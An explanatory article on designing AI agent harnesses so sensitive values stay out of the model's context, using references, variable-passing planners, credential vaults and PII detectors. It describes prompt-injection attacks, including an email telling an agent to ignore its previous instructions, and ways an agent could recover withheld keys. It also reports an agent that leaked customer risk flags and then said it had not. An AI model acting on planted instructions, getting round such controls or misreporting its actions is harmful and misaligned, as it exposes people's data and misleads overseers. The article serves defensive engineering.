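# Keeping Sensitive Data Out of an AI Agent's Context: References, Code and Purpose-Limited Sessions

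## What does it mean to keep data out of an agent's context?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It may search a mailbox, query a database, edit a file or send a message, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. The model reads and produces text and has no direct view of the mailbox or database, so anything it takes into account at a step must be in the text it receives then. That text is its context, which consists of the instructions, the user's messages, the results of earlier tool calls and any notes from memory.

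Keeping a value out of the context means arranging the software so that the value never appears in the text the model reads, even if the task depends on it. For example, a clinic might want an agent to send appointment reminders to 200 patients. The agent may see appointment times and departments, but not phone numbers, diagnoses or laboratory values. Sending the reminders requires phone numbers, so some part of the system other than the model has to handle them. The diagnoses and laboratory values are in the same patient records, but the task doesn't need them.

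### The agent loop

Engineers call the ordinary software around the model the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. Other agents follow much the same pattern. The harness assembles the context from the instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The model runs nothing itself, so the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* summarizes this as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model.

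Suppose the clinic runs this loop with no protection. The model requests tomorrow's appointments, the harness queries the database, and the database returns 200 complete patient records. The model needs only times and departments, but the harness adds whatever the tool returns to the context, so all 200 records end up there.

The harness therefore controls what enters the context, which tool calls go ahead, and what arguments they use. It does this with ordinary code, which applies the same rule every time. It is much harder to predict what the model will do with text it has already read.

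### Why a value is hard to contain once it is in

Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) explain in their survey *Agents That Know Too Much* that an agent can give away private data in its answers, and also in the queries it writes, the arguments it passes to tools, the notes it saves and the messages it sends to other agents. Filtering the answer was enough when language models only answered questions, but it no longer is. At the clinic, a diagnosis could turn up in the wording of a reminder, or in a search that the agent sends to an outside service.

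Memory makes the problem last longer. When a context approaches its maximum length, many harnesses have the model summarise it and start again from the summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. Agents also write notes to files and read them back hours or days later. Both practices are useful, but a summary or note can still contain a diagnosis after the original record has been deleted.

Logs are another copy of the data. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where thirty experts ran into a trade-off: a medical agent needs an audit trail because its errors can be catastrophic, but the audit trail may itself contain intimate patient information.

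If the clinic uses a hosted model, every turn of the loop also sends the context to the model provider's servers. Codex resends the conversation history with each request, partly to support customers who have opted for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their data. The provider still receives the data under such an arrangement, even though it doesn't keep it. If the clinic's rules forbid passing diagnoses to an outside company, the breach happens when the record enters the context, even if the agent never reveals it to anyone else.

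### Telling, filtering and withholding

The simplest approach is to tell the model not to use or repeat the data. A more elaborate one is to filter sensitive items out of the agent's drafts before they are sent. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests both in 117 scenarios set in a simulated workspace of six applications, where an agent has to pass on some information and leave out other information that appears beside it.

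They tested three protective prompts on three models. Among the runs in which the agents attempted the task, the share with a leak fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, depending on the prompt, and the agents conveyed the required information more often. The filter, a separate model that redacted each draft, cut leakage across all runs from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of outputs with the required information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it removed details that the recipient needed.

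Clear instructions are therefore worth writing, and they worked better than this filter, though one with more information about the task might do better. But even with the best prompt, roughly one attempt in six still leaked data. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so the rate in everyday use may well be lower, but a clinic with 200 patients cannot accept a rate like that.

A model can also leak a secret without stating it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that a model can correctly refuse to reveal a secret and still produce harmless-looking text from which a trained decoder recovers information about it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes a more everyday example, in which a model told to hide the word "patience" wrote about an enraged day trader smashing up furniture. A filter that searches for the secret finds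 nothing in such text. Fairoze and colleagues' attack requires an adversary who has studied the particular model, so a clinic is more likely to lose data in other ways.

Withholding the data avoids these problems because a model cannot repeat or hint at a value it never received. However, the agent also cannot check or reason about the value, and the operator now has to trust the harness to keep it out.

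### What agents do with data they can read

The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes jointly tested whether agents leak data when nobody attacks them or asks them to do anything improper. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 routine tasks, including welcoming new employees, handling a refund and moving configuration files from a private code repository to a public one. The tools returned what the real services would return, and the agent had to work out which data was relevant.

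Three models, which the institutes do not name, attempted each task ten times. Each institute built its own version of the test, so there were 720 runs in all. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password that one program uses to access another). People rechecked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grader on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's version and 95.6% in Korea's.

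The agents met most of the individual criteria, including 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model and the set of tasks. But only 16.7% to 58.3% of runs in Singapore's version and 15.0% to 35.0% in Korea's were both fully correct and fully safe. These lower figures should worry a clinic, because a long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake, and a single diagnosis in the wrong message is a breach.

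In one task, a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not disclose. In Singapore's runs, two of the models met every correctness criterion every time, but neither had a fully safe run. The remaining model was fully safe in all 60 of its runs on the Singapore tasks, including this one, but in only 33 of 55 on the Korean tasks.

In the refund task, an agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the internal risk flags on a customer's account. It then included them in its reply to the customer, and afterwards reported that it had not revealed them. More explicit instructions would hardly have helped, because the agent had already restated the rule correctly.

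Newer models still leak sensitive data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, ran 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, to 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in a Google harness. The benchmark is a stress test that keeps only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so comparisons within it are more informative than the absolute rates. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 43.6% of tasks in a different harness, OpenClaw. When the agents attempted each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. This matters for a job that runs every day, such as sending appointment reminders.

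### What makes a category inadmissible

The agents in that benchmark were better at protecting data that looks sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details they were supposed to protect, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. But how sensitive data looks is a poor guide to whether an agent should have it. An inadmissible category is data that the rules for a task forbid the agent to read, and those rules come from several sources.

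Some restrictions on sharing data come from law. HIPAA, the American health-privacy statute, limits who may receive a patient's diagnosis, and FERPA does the same for a student's education records. Other restrictions come from contracts. A company's licence for source code may bar it from showing the code to third parties, including the provider of a hosted model. Some data must also be kept secret because others could misuse it. The configuration files in the institutes' migration task contained deployment tokens and access keys, which would be dangerous for anyone else to have, whether or not a statute mentions them.

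The remaining reason to keep data out of an agent's context is that the task doesn't require it. In one of the onboarding tasks, the files that departing employees left for their successors also contained their own health information, which the successors didn't need. Data-protection law addresses such cases through the principle of data minimisation, alongside the rule that data collected for one purpose should not be used for another.

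People disagree most about which information is irrelevant. A human checker who reviewed 157 protected items in Guo and colleagues' benchmark accepted 94.3% of the classifications but thought, for instance, that hotel staff might reasonably learn some of a guest's preferences. Such disagreement is a good reason to settle the list of inadmissible information before the session starts instead of leaving it to the model partway through. Each task also needs its own list, because a phone number is inadmissible for the clinic's reminder agent but ordinary for the receptionist who calls patients back.

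### Labels that travel with the data

Once the categories are decided, software can track them. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, works out the label of anything derived from it, and checks the label before the data moves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

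A confidentiality label can simply be the set of people who may read something. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only the people in both sets may read a text that draws on both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Before sending that text, the harness checks that every recipient belongs to the resulting set. An integrity label similarly records whether data came from a trusted source, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted.

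A language model mixes everything it reads, which makes it hard to establish which parts of a context influenced a given sentence. The cautious rule is therefore to give the model's output the combined label of the entire context. Under that rule, one laboratory value in the clinic agent's context would mark every later message as confidential, and the check would block even a harmless "see you at ten". This is why labels and withholding work well together. FIDES can store a restricted result outside the context and let the model pass it along by name, without changing the context's label.

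Labels track data that the agent copies, but not information that its choices reveal, a limitation Costa and colleagues acknowledge. If the clinic's agent orders a special transport service only for patients with a certain diagnosis, anyone who can see the orders learns something about those patients, even though the agent never copied a diagnosis into them.

### Three threats

The evaluations above measure the threat of accidental disclosure. Nobody wants the data to get out, but the agent includes it anyway because the data was in its context.

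Another threat is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward a message to an attacker. At the clinic, somebody could type a similar command into the "reason for visit" box on a booking form. If the phone numbers are not in the context, the agent cannot recite them to the attacker. But it can still misuse its tools, for example by sending 200 patients a false message without seeing their numbers. FIDES can therefore also refuse any consequential tool call that the model makes after reading untrusted text.

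The agent may also try to recover data it was denied, even without a hostile aim. For example, if a reminder fails, an agent trying to correct the phone number might find an old contact list on a shared drive or work out the number from what it can still see.

A technique can work well against one of these threats and poorly against another. Keeping the value out of the agent's context is mostly enough to prevent accidents. Defending against planted instructions also requires limiting the agent's tools, and an agent that searches for the value will find any route to it that the designers left open.

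### The clinic's options

With references, the harness replaces each phone number with a name such as [PHONE_1] before the appointment list enters the context, and keeps the real numbers in a separate table, the registry. The agent writes the reminder and calls the messaging tool to send it to [PHONE_1], and the harness puts the real number back when the tool runs. The harness can remove the diagnoses and laboratory values altogether, because no tool needs them.

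In a code-mediated session, the agent sees the column names of the patient table but none of the rows. It writes a short program that reads the table where the clinic keeps it, fills in each patient's time and department, and sends the messages. An output gate, which checks what may return to the context, lets through only the counts: 197 sent, 3 failed.

In a purpose-scoped session, the clinic declares the purpose before the agent starts, in this case sending appointment reminders. The software then loads only appointment numbers, times and departments. It gives the agent one tool, which takes an appointment number, looks up the phone number without showing it to the agent, and sends the reminder. The agent has no patient table to query, and the session contains no diagnoses that an attacker could extract with a planted instruction.

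If the code in the code-mediated session returns only the count, the agent never reads any patient's department. With references or a purpose-scoped session, the agent does read the department, and anyone who sees "oncology" beside an appointment can guess much of the diagnosis.

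## How can an agent use a value it cannot see?

An agent can use a phone number it has never read if the harness gives it a name for the number and replaces the name with the number when a tool runs. Ordinary programs already work this way. A programmer can write a line of code that posts a letter to `customer.address` without knowing any customer's address. This is harder with an agent because the model normally reads each result before it chooses the next step.

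### The Dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison proposed the design that FIDES later built on. He was more worried about prompt injection than privacy, and wanted an assistant that could summarise a stranger's email without obeying commands hidden in it.

The pattern uses two models. The privileged model can call tools but reads only trusted text, mainly what the user types. The quarantined model reads the emails and has no tools, so a command planted in an email can at most distort that model's output. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the Controller, passes material between them.

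Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the Controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The Controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and reports to the privileged model only that the summary is ready. Finally, the privileged model requests that the Controller display `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary.

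Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, makes the assistant clumsier, and fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text through to the privileged model. A single mistake can expose private data just as easily. For example, a harness might hide 199 phone numbers but let through an error message containing the 200th.

### The variable-passing planner

Costa and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm, the variable-passing planner. A planner, in their terms, is the part of the harness that chooses what to send to the model and which tool calls to make. In simplified form, theirs works like this:

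```
when a tool returns a result v:
    x = a fresh name
    registry[x] = v
    add x to the context in place of v
    ask the model for its next step

when the model calls a tool f with some arguments:
    run f with EXPAND(arguments)

EXPAND(arguments):
    for each argument:
        if it is a reference, use registry[reference]
        otherwise, use it as the model wrote it
```

For example, a user asks the agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The model calls `read_emails(number=3)` and gets back only the name `#read_emails_0`. It then calls `send_message` with that name as the message, and the harness fills in the emails.

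Models sometimes get variable names wrong, and Costa and colleagues saw an agent fail its task because it confused variables. A harness can prevent some of these errors with constrained decoding, which restricts what the model can write at a given point. The model can then write only names that exist, although it can still pick the wrong one.

This planner hides too much for the clinic. When the agent asks for tomorrow's appointments, it gets a single name for all 200 records. It could pass that name to a tool that accepts a whole list, but it couldn't write "see you at ten in cardiology", because the time and department are hidden too.

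### Hiding only the restricted fields

FIDES therefore adds a function called HIDE, which goes through a tool's result piece by piece and uses the labels described earlier:

```
HIDE(v):
    if the context's label does not cover v's label:
        x = a fresh name
        registry[x] = v, together with its label
        return x
    if v is a list or a record:
        return v with HIDE applied to each part
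    return v
```

When labels are sets of permitted readers, the second line tests whether everyone who may read the context may also read the field. If C is the set of people who may read the context and F the set who may read the field, HIDE replaces the field unless C ⊆ F.

The clinic could count the model provider as a reader. This is an adaptation, because Costa and colleagues assume a trusted model. The context's readers are then {reception, nurses, provider}. Appointment times have the same readers, so they stay visible. Phone numbers have only {reception, nurses}, which excludes the provider, so HIDE replaces them. The context's label doesn't change, because no data with tighter restrictions has entered the context.

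Here is one reminder from start to finish:

| Step | What the model reads or writes | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests tomorrow's appointments | Runs the query and receives complete records |
| 2 | Nothing yet | Deletes the diagnoses and laboratory values, and stores 555-0142 in the registry as [PHONE_1] |
| 3 | Reads "10:00, cardiology, [PHONE_1]" | Waits for the model's next step |
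| 4 | Calls `send_message` with [PHONE_1] as the recipient and a text about the appointment | Checks that this tool may receive the number, expands the name and sends the message |
| 5 | Reads "delivered" | Removes the number from the messaging service's reply before adding the reply to the context |

HIDE on its own would also have given the diagnosis a name. But no tool in this task needs the diagnosis, and deleting the field is safer than keeping it in a registry where a tool might later restore it.

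An agent may make a decision using only the fields it can still read. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The harness hid the transactions' subject lines but left the amounts and dates visible. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without looking at the subject line. It completed the task, but an operator might not want an agent to take such a step after seeing only part of the evidence.

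HIDE can act on confidentiality labels, but in their experiments Costa and colleagues hid fields only because they were untrusted. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework, and its automatic hiding also focuses on untrusted data. Microsoft gives an internal database as an example of a trusted source. If the clinic labelled its patient table as trusted and highly sensitive, as seems natural, the automatic setting would put the diagnoses into the context in full. The framework could still block the agent from posting them somewhere public. To keep them from the model, the clinic would have to store them in the registry itself or leave them out of the query.

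### What a sound reference needs

A reference should reveal nothing about its value. It can be a random string or a counter, provided that the counter doesn't follow a revealing order, such as the alphabetical order of patients' surnames. A hash, which is a code computed from the value, always gives the same phone number the same reference, but anyone who knows the method can compute the hash of every possible phone number and look for a match.

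In most designs, the name shows what kind of value it stands for. FIDES builds each name from the tool, a sequence number and the field, as in `#read_emails_0.subject`. *SlotGuard* (2026), which describes a system that hides local data from remote models, argues that a bare word such as PATH removes too much because the model loses the type, location and syntax it needs to write a valid tool call. Revealing the type is harmless for [PHONE_1], since nearly every patient has a phone number, but it is a mistake for a name like `#record_12.hiv_result`, from which the model can learn that the patient took an HIV test.

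References should also expire with the session. Suppose yesterday's agent saved a note to retry [PHONE_1], and today the harness has given that name to somebody else's number. The retry would then go to a stranger. If sessions share a registry, an agent could also take a name from an old log and use it to reach another user's value. The harness should keep a separate registry for each session, never reuse a name, and reject any name it did not issue in the current session. *Turn* (2026) describes a programming language for agents with a similar rule for credentials, where two requests for access to the same service produce handles with no shared state. If the clinic's work runs over several days, the agent can save the appointment number and get a new reference in the morning.

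Only permitted tools should be able to restore a value. If EXPAND worked for every tool, the agent could put [PHONE_1] into a web search and the harness would send the number to the search engine. The agent could also write [PHONE_1] to a file and read the file back, which would put the real number in its context.

The permission has to cover the argument as well as the tool. `send_message` needs a phone number as its recipient, but if the harness also expands names in the message text, one patient could receive another patient's number. FIDES keeps the label attached when it expands a name, so the harness can check the recipients of each argument separately. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, addresses the same problem by turning the user's request into a short program and checking at each step that data goes only to the right places, as Willison explains.

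Finally, the harness has to hide values again when a tool sends them back. A messaging service given the real number may reply "Delivered to 555-0142", or return an error saying 555-0142 is not a valid number. *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (2026) gives this as one reason masking the first prompt is not enough. Its system replaces references with the real values just before a trusted tool runs, then processes the tool's reply before the next request goes to the remote model.

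FIDES does the same thing cautiously, by giving a tool's result the labels of all the arguments in the call. Any reply to a call that used the phone number therefore counts as restricted, and HIDE replaces it. This works even if the service reformats the number, which a search for the original digits could miss. But the agent can't tell whether the message arrived. The clinic can solve this by having the tool return a separate status field, limited to "delivered" or "failed", and marking that field as readable.

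### Why "inspect" must be refused

Sometimes the agent can't choose its next step without knowing what a variable contains. FIDES therefore offers a tool called `inspect`, which puts the stored value into the context and raises the context's label to match.

This is a reasonable tradeoff for untrusted text. The agent reads the stranger's email, and from then on the harness refuses any consequential tool call that the email might have influenced. An injected command causes harm through the agent's later actions, so the harness can still prevent that harm after the agent has read the email.

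For an inadmissible category, the harm occurs as soon as the model reads the value. The raised label can stop the agent from emailing a diagnosis, but the model provider has already received it. The harness must therefore refuse `inspect` for such values, whatever reason the model gives. Goel and Gurevych's tests of protective prompts suggest that instructing the model not to use the tool would be too weak.

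Having a quarantined model read the value instead solves only part of the problem. If the rule forbids sending diagnoses to an outside company, the clinic can't send them to that model either, unless it runs the model on its own machines.

The defaults in Microsoft's framework are better suited to handling untrusted text than to protecting forbidden data. Microsoft lists `inspect_variable` among the security tools allowed automatically, even after the agent has read untrusted content, and pairs it with an audit log. The log would help the clinic discover a breach only after it had happened.

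The secret store in OpenClaw, an agent harness, comes closer to what is needed. Its protected secrets are write-only, meaning that once an operator has saved one, no command returns it to the agent or an administrator. The store also has a second type of entry that agents can read, print and transmit, so the protection depends on the operator choosing the right type.

### Passwords and keys

A password or an API key is easier to hide than a phone number because the agent never needs to know its content. The agent only needs the service to accept the request. With a phone number, an agent might reasonably want to check whether it has enough digits, or whether two patients share it.

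An agent that works through fixed tools doesn't need a reference. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, from the login software company Auth0, describes a mistake its author has seen several times. A developer builds a tool for sending notifications that takes a server key, a device and a message. The model has to fill in all three, so the developer puts the real key in the model's instructions. Anyone who can get the model to repeat its instructions then has the key. The developer can fix this by removing the key from the tool's parameters. The model then supplies only the device and the message, and the code that carries out the call fetches the key.

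Keys are harder to protect when an agent writes its own commands. A coding agent may contact a service through a program it has just written, so there is no fixed function to hold the key. Programs usually read keys from environment variables, which are named settings on the machine where they run, but the agent's own programs can read these too. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* therefore warns that a secret copied from a secure store into the environment is still exposed to agent-generated code. The key has to stay outside the sandbox, the isolated machine where the agent's commands run.

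### Inserting the key on the way out

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains how the company's hosted agents can use a value they cannot see. Suppose the clinic's agent writes its own requests to a messaging service. The clinic first saves the service's key in a vault and lists the hosts (internet addresses) that may receive it, then attaches the vault when it starts a session. In that session, the sandbox contains an environment variable with the key's usual name and a meaningless placeholder as its value.

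The agent writes a request as usual, with the placeholder where the key belongs. As the request leaves the sandbox, software on the outside replaces the placeholder with the real key if the destination is on a list of allowed hosts. Otherwise, the placeholder goes out unchanged and is useless to whoever receives it. An operator can leave the list of hosts unrestricted, though Anthropic strongly advises against it. A planted instruction could then direct the agent's request to an attacker's server, and the software would add the real key.

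The placeholder's position in the request also matters. Most services expect the key in a header, one of the short fields that come before the request's main content (the body). If the software also replaces placeholders in the body, the agent can recover the key through an approved service. For instance, the agent could save a note containing the placeholder to an online notebook. The software would substitute the real key as it sent the request, and the agent could then read the key in the saved note. Anthropic lets operators limit replacement to headers, but if they omit the setting entirely, replacement applies to both headers and body.

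Most of this traffic is encrypted, so a proxy must decrypt it before editing it. *Security & limits*, the documentation of a smaller agent service called 21st.dev, describes a sandbox that trusts a certificate belonging to the service. The proxy uses this certificate to decrypt each request, inserts the key, and opens a new encrypted connection to the destination. The proxy can read whatever the agent sends through it, including any patient data, so the clinic has to trust it with that data.

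Some software doesn't work with a placeholder. A program may check the key's format when it starts and reject the placeholder. Other programs use the key to compute a signature for each request and never send the key itself. Amazon's cloud services work this way, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid.

### When the secret comes back

Anthropic's replacement works only on outgoing requests. Some services exchange a long-term key for a temporary token that gives the same access, and that token arrives in the sandbox unhidden, where the agent can read it. Anthropic recommends that operators make the exchange themselves and store the token in the vault. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy with a setting that deliberately passes real login tokens into the sandbox, and notes that this weakens the isolation.

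OpenAI's *Shell* documents an equivalent feature called domain secrets. The model and the sandbox handle a name such as `$API_KEY`, and a separate program inserts the real value only for approved destinations. OpenAI's example has the agent send a dummy key to httpbin.org, a public testing service that returns the headers it receives, and then describe what it sees. That reply would bring the key into the context unless something hid the key again on the way back.

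Another example in OpenAI's current guide is safer. It requests a page that returns only a status code, discards the reply's content, and tells the agent never to print headers or secret values. Discarding the content is a real protection, but the agent may not follow the instruction. An operator who approves a destination should find out whether that destination ever repeats what it receives.

The sandbox usually still needs a credential of its own, if only to connect to the system that runs it. OpenAI accepts that the agent's code can read this credential, but limits it to connecting environments. At 21st.dev, the token in the sandbox works only at the proxy, gives access only to the vaults chosen for that session, and soon expires. Someone who stole either credential would get much less access than they would from the clinic's messaging key.

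### Misusing access without the key

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of one such system, Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code named the service it needed and completed an authenticated call without ever holding a reusable key, and unrelated destinations received no credentials. Because the test used only read requests, in an account the researchers had set up, it gives little evidence about the harm an agent could do with its access. The paper says the remaining risk lies in how much access the agent has and which actions somebody must approve.

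Security engineers have long called this problem the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. If a planted command makes the clinic's agent send 200 false cancellations, the proxy will add the correct key to all 200 requests, and they will appear valid to the messaging service.

Hiding the key is still worthwhile because the agent can then use it only through the proxy, where the clinic can log the agent's requests, limit their number or cut them off. Anyone who stole a copy of the key could send messages from anywhere until the clinic noticed and replaced it.

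As a further safeguard, restricting what the agent's access allows makes more sense than asking a person to approve each action. Willison expects people to get tired of the dialogs and click "OK" to everything, which they surely would with 200 nearly identical reminders. The clinic's tool could send only a fixed text, only to patients with an appointment the next day, and only once to each. A manipulated agent could then do little worse than send a correct reminder at an inconvenient time.

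A hidden database password needs the same treatment, because hiding it doesn't protect the data behind it. If the account can read the whole patient table, the agent can request every diagnosis and the results will enter its context. The clinic should give the agent an account that can't read the diagnosis columns. Anthropic lists its hosted agents as not eligible for HIPAA and keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, so an American clinic would also have to keep patient records out of those sessions, even if the vault protected its keys.

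## How are sensitive values found, replaced and put back?

In the clinic's patient table, the column names identify which values are phone numbers, so the harness can use ordinary code to replace every entry in that column. Free text has no such labels. A receptionist might type "daughter Ana will drive her, ring 555-0199 after chemo" into a notes box. Software called a detector then has to recognise the name, the phone number and the strong hint about a diagnosis. Anything it misses enters the context unchanged.

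The clinic can leave the notes out of its query for reminders, but an agent that sorts patients' emails or summarises complaints cannot avoid free text, because it has nothing else to work with.

### What detectors miss

The simplest detectors look for patterns. An email address contains an @ sign, and a payment card number passes an arithmetic test that most other numbers of the same length fail. Names follow no fixed pattern, so most systems add a named-entity recogniser, a trained model that marks the people, places and organisations in a text.

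*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that runs on the user's own computer and masks queries before they go to a hosted model. Its patterns alone found 48.7% of the sensitive values in 1,060 test queries. Adding a recogniser raised this to 95.1%, and adding a second raised it to 96.6%. These figures are probably too high, because Claude Sonnet generated the queries and Jathanna tuned the detector's thresholds on the same data.

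Ma, Wu and Yan (2026), in *BodhiPromptShield*, ran a wider comparison on 300 documents from AI4Privacy, a collection with the personal data already marked, and on 493 records of agents at work from a benchmark called PrivacyLens. These are five of their ten methods:

| Method | Identifiers left, AI4Privacy | Identifiers left, PrivacyLens | Harmless text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 67.4% | 11.8% | 98% and 99% |
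| Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit | 52.2% | 8.9% | 97% and 93% |
| Patterns and a recogniser, with false values | 46.7% | 1.4% | 95% and 91% |
| A small language model that rewrites the text | 22.1% | 60.3% | 94% and 93% |
| A classifier trained on labelled examples | 7.4% | 1.8% | 80% and 75% |

The ranking depends heavily on the text. The rewriting model came second of these five on one collection and last on the other. The trained classifier did well on both, but it was trained on other AI4Privacy documents, and it also removed a fifth to a quarter of the harmless text.

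A clinic should also be careful about which documents its detector was trained on. When Ma and colleagues trained the classifier on general documents and tested it on clinical ones, it left 6.1% of the identifiers exposed, compared with 75.4% when they trained it on clinical documents and tested it on general ones. A detector trained only on medical notes might therefore leave many identifiers exposed in patients' ordinary emails.

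Unusual writing also causes detectors to miss sensitive values. BodhiPromptShield's simple default detector missed 99.7% of the cases it had previously caught when invisible characters were inserted into words. The trained classifier withstood that trick, but it missed 28.2% of the identifiers it had previously caught when the digits were spelled out. A patient can cause the same kind of miss unintentionally by writing "five five five, oh one nine nine".

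No later step can make up for a miss. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PAAC*, express this as an inequality. If *r* is the share of sensitive items that the detector finds and *N* is the average number of items in a text, then

average number leaked ≥ (1 − *r*) × *N*

If the clinic's emails contain 1,000 sensitive items and the detector finds 90% of them, at least 100 remain in the text, however well the software hides the other 900. Likewise, in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) combined one detector with three ways of replacing what it found: placeholders, random false values, and false values written by a small model. With each method, 24.9% of the sensitive strings remained in the text.

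### PAAC: a model proposes and code replaces

Pattern-based detectors find only the categories they were programmed to find. A language model can follow an instruction such as "also hide product names and booking codes", but it is less reliable at copying text exactly, and a tool call fails if a single character is wrong. PAAC, a system built by Yuan and colleagues, therefore uses a small model on the user's device to suggest what to hide, ordinary code to replace it, and a stronger model in the cloud to plan.

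In their example, Alice has $1,234 in the bank, owes $1,000 in rent and asks how much she will have left. The cloud model reads the question with BALANCE and RENT in place of the two amounts and plans the call `subtract(BALANCE, RENT)`. Code on the device then puts the numbers back, runs the subtraction and gets $234.

The masking step works roughly like this:

```
MASK(text, policy, registry):
    pairs, masked = the local model's proposal
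    if restoring masked with pairs gives back text exactly:
        add all the pairs to the registry
        result = masked
    else:
        add only the pairs whose values really occur in text
        result = text
    return result with every registered value replaced
```

The policy is a plain-language checklist that the user can extend. The registry only grows, so once the local model detects a value, it stays hidden for the rest of the task, even if the model misses it later. After each tool call, the local model condenses the result into a few short findings, and the device masks those before sending them to the cloud.

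The check in the middle detects garbled and invented text, but not sensitive values that the local model missed. If the model leaves a patient's name in place, the masked text still restores perfectly and passes the check. The check therefore improves the accuracy of tool calls more than it protects privacy, which still depends on the local model finding every sensitive value.

The local model can also hide too much. In one task about a video of birds, the registry listed "highest", "species", "bird" and even "on" as numbers. Yuan and colleagues accept such mistakes because masking too much only makes the agent less useful, while a leak is irreversible.

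Having code do the replacing also helps against planted instructions. Yuan and colleagues put text into tool results that told the local model to stop masking or to copy out private values. At worst, 0.2% of the sensitive content reached the cloud. The device had registered the values in the user's question before any tool ran, and the local model could not unregister them. A value that first appears in a poisoned tool result doesn't have that protection.

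### How well PAAC works

Yuan and colleagues tested PAAC on simulated customer service tasks from the τ²-Bench benchmark, 50 for an airline and 115 for a shop, and on 20 GAIA research questions that require web searches and files. They used Gemini 3 Flash in the cloud and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on the device.

They compared it with three alternatives. One was a single cloud agent behind a pattern-based masker. Another was PAPILLON, in which a local model rewrites the user's whole request to remove private details. The last was PRISM, which detects sensitive values and replaces them with randomly altered ones. At the strictest setting, each system had to hide names, contact details, order numbers and dates, and also products, prices and search results:

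| System | Airline: solved / leaked | Shop: solved / leaked | GAIA: solved / leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud agent with pattern-based masking | 66.7% / 49.9% | 28.4% / 51.5% | 23.3% / 15.1% |
| PAPILLON | 54.7% / 94.4% | 39.8% / 95.5% | 35.0% / 86.7% |
| PRISM | 48.0% / 56.4% | 10.5% / 55.3% | 16.7% / 47.0% |
| PAAC | 64.0% / 15.7% | 58.5% / 16.2% | 31.7% / 20.0% |

On the customer-service tasks, PAAC leaked about a third as much as pattern-based masking. It had no such advantage on GAIA, where many of the sensitive items were ordinary names and numbers that a standard recogniser finds easily.

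Better masking explains only part of PAAC's lead in accuracy. With masking switched off, PAAC solved 89.8% of the shop tasks, compared with 59.6% for the single cloud agent, so dividing the work between two models also helps. The strictest masking setting lowered PAAC's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the airline tasks, 31 on the shop tasks and 27 on GAIA. A version that plans several lines of work in parallel solved 60% of the GAIA questions with or without masking, but there were only 20 questions, so each one counts for five percentage points.

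To measure leakage, three language models listed the private items in each request, and code checked which items reached the cloud. The rates therefore largely exclude values that first appear in later tool results. Even so, a rate of 15.7% means that roughly one private item in six reached the cloud. That is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise send everything, but far too much for a clinic that must not send any diagnosis to an outside company. With the less strict setting, which leaves products and prices visible, the rate fell to 5.6% on both sets of customer-service tasks.

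On a laptop with an Apple M4 Pro chip, PAAC's local model took 47 seconds per airline task, including about 30 seconds to mask the initial request, which contained the customer's full record.

### When to put a value back

An agent copies text as it works, so masking has to happen before the first copy. In a simple agent that Ma and colleagues built for testing, 48.7% of the sensitive items in an unprotected document appeared in its search queries, 74.8% in its tool calls and 100% in its saved notes. When the trained classifier masked the text at the start, only 3.4% of the items reached the notes.

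The system also has to decide when to restore the real values. With early restoration, they return while the agent is still planning, so the clinic's agent would have the real phone number in its context as it drafts the reminder. With late restoration, as in the clinic's reminder example, the number returns only when the authorised messaging tool runs.

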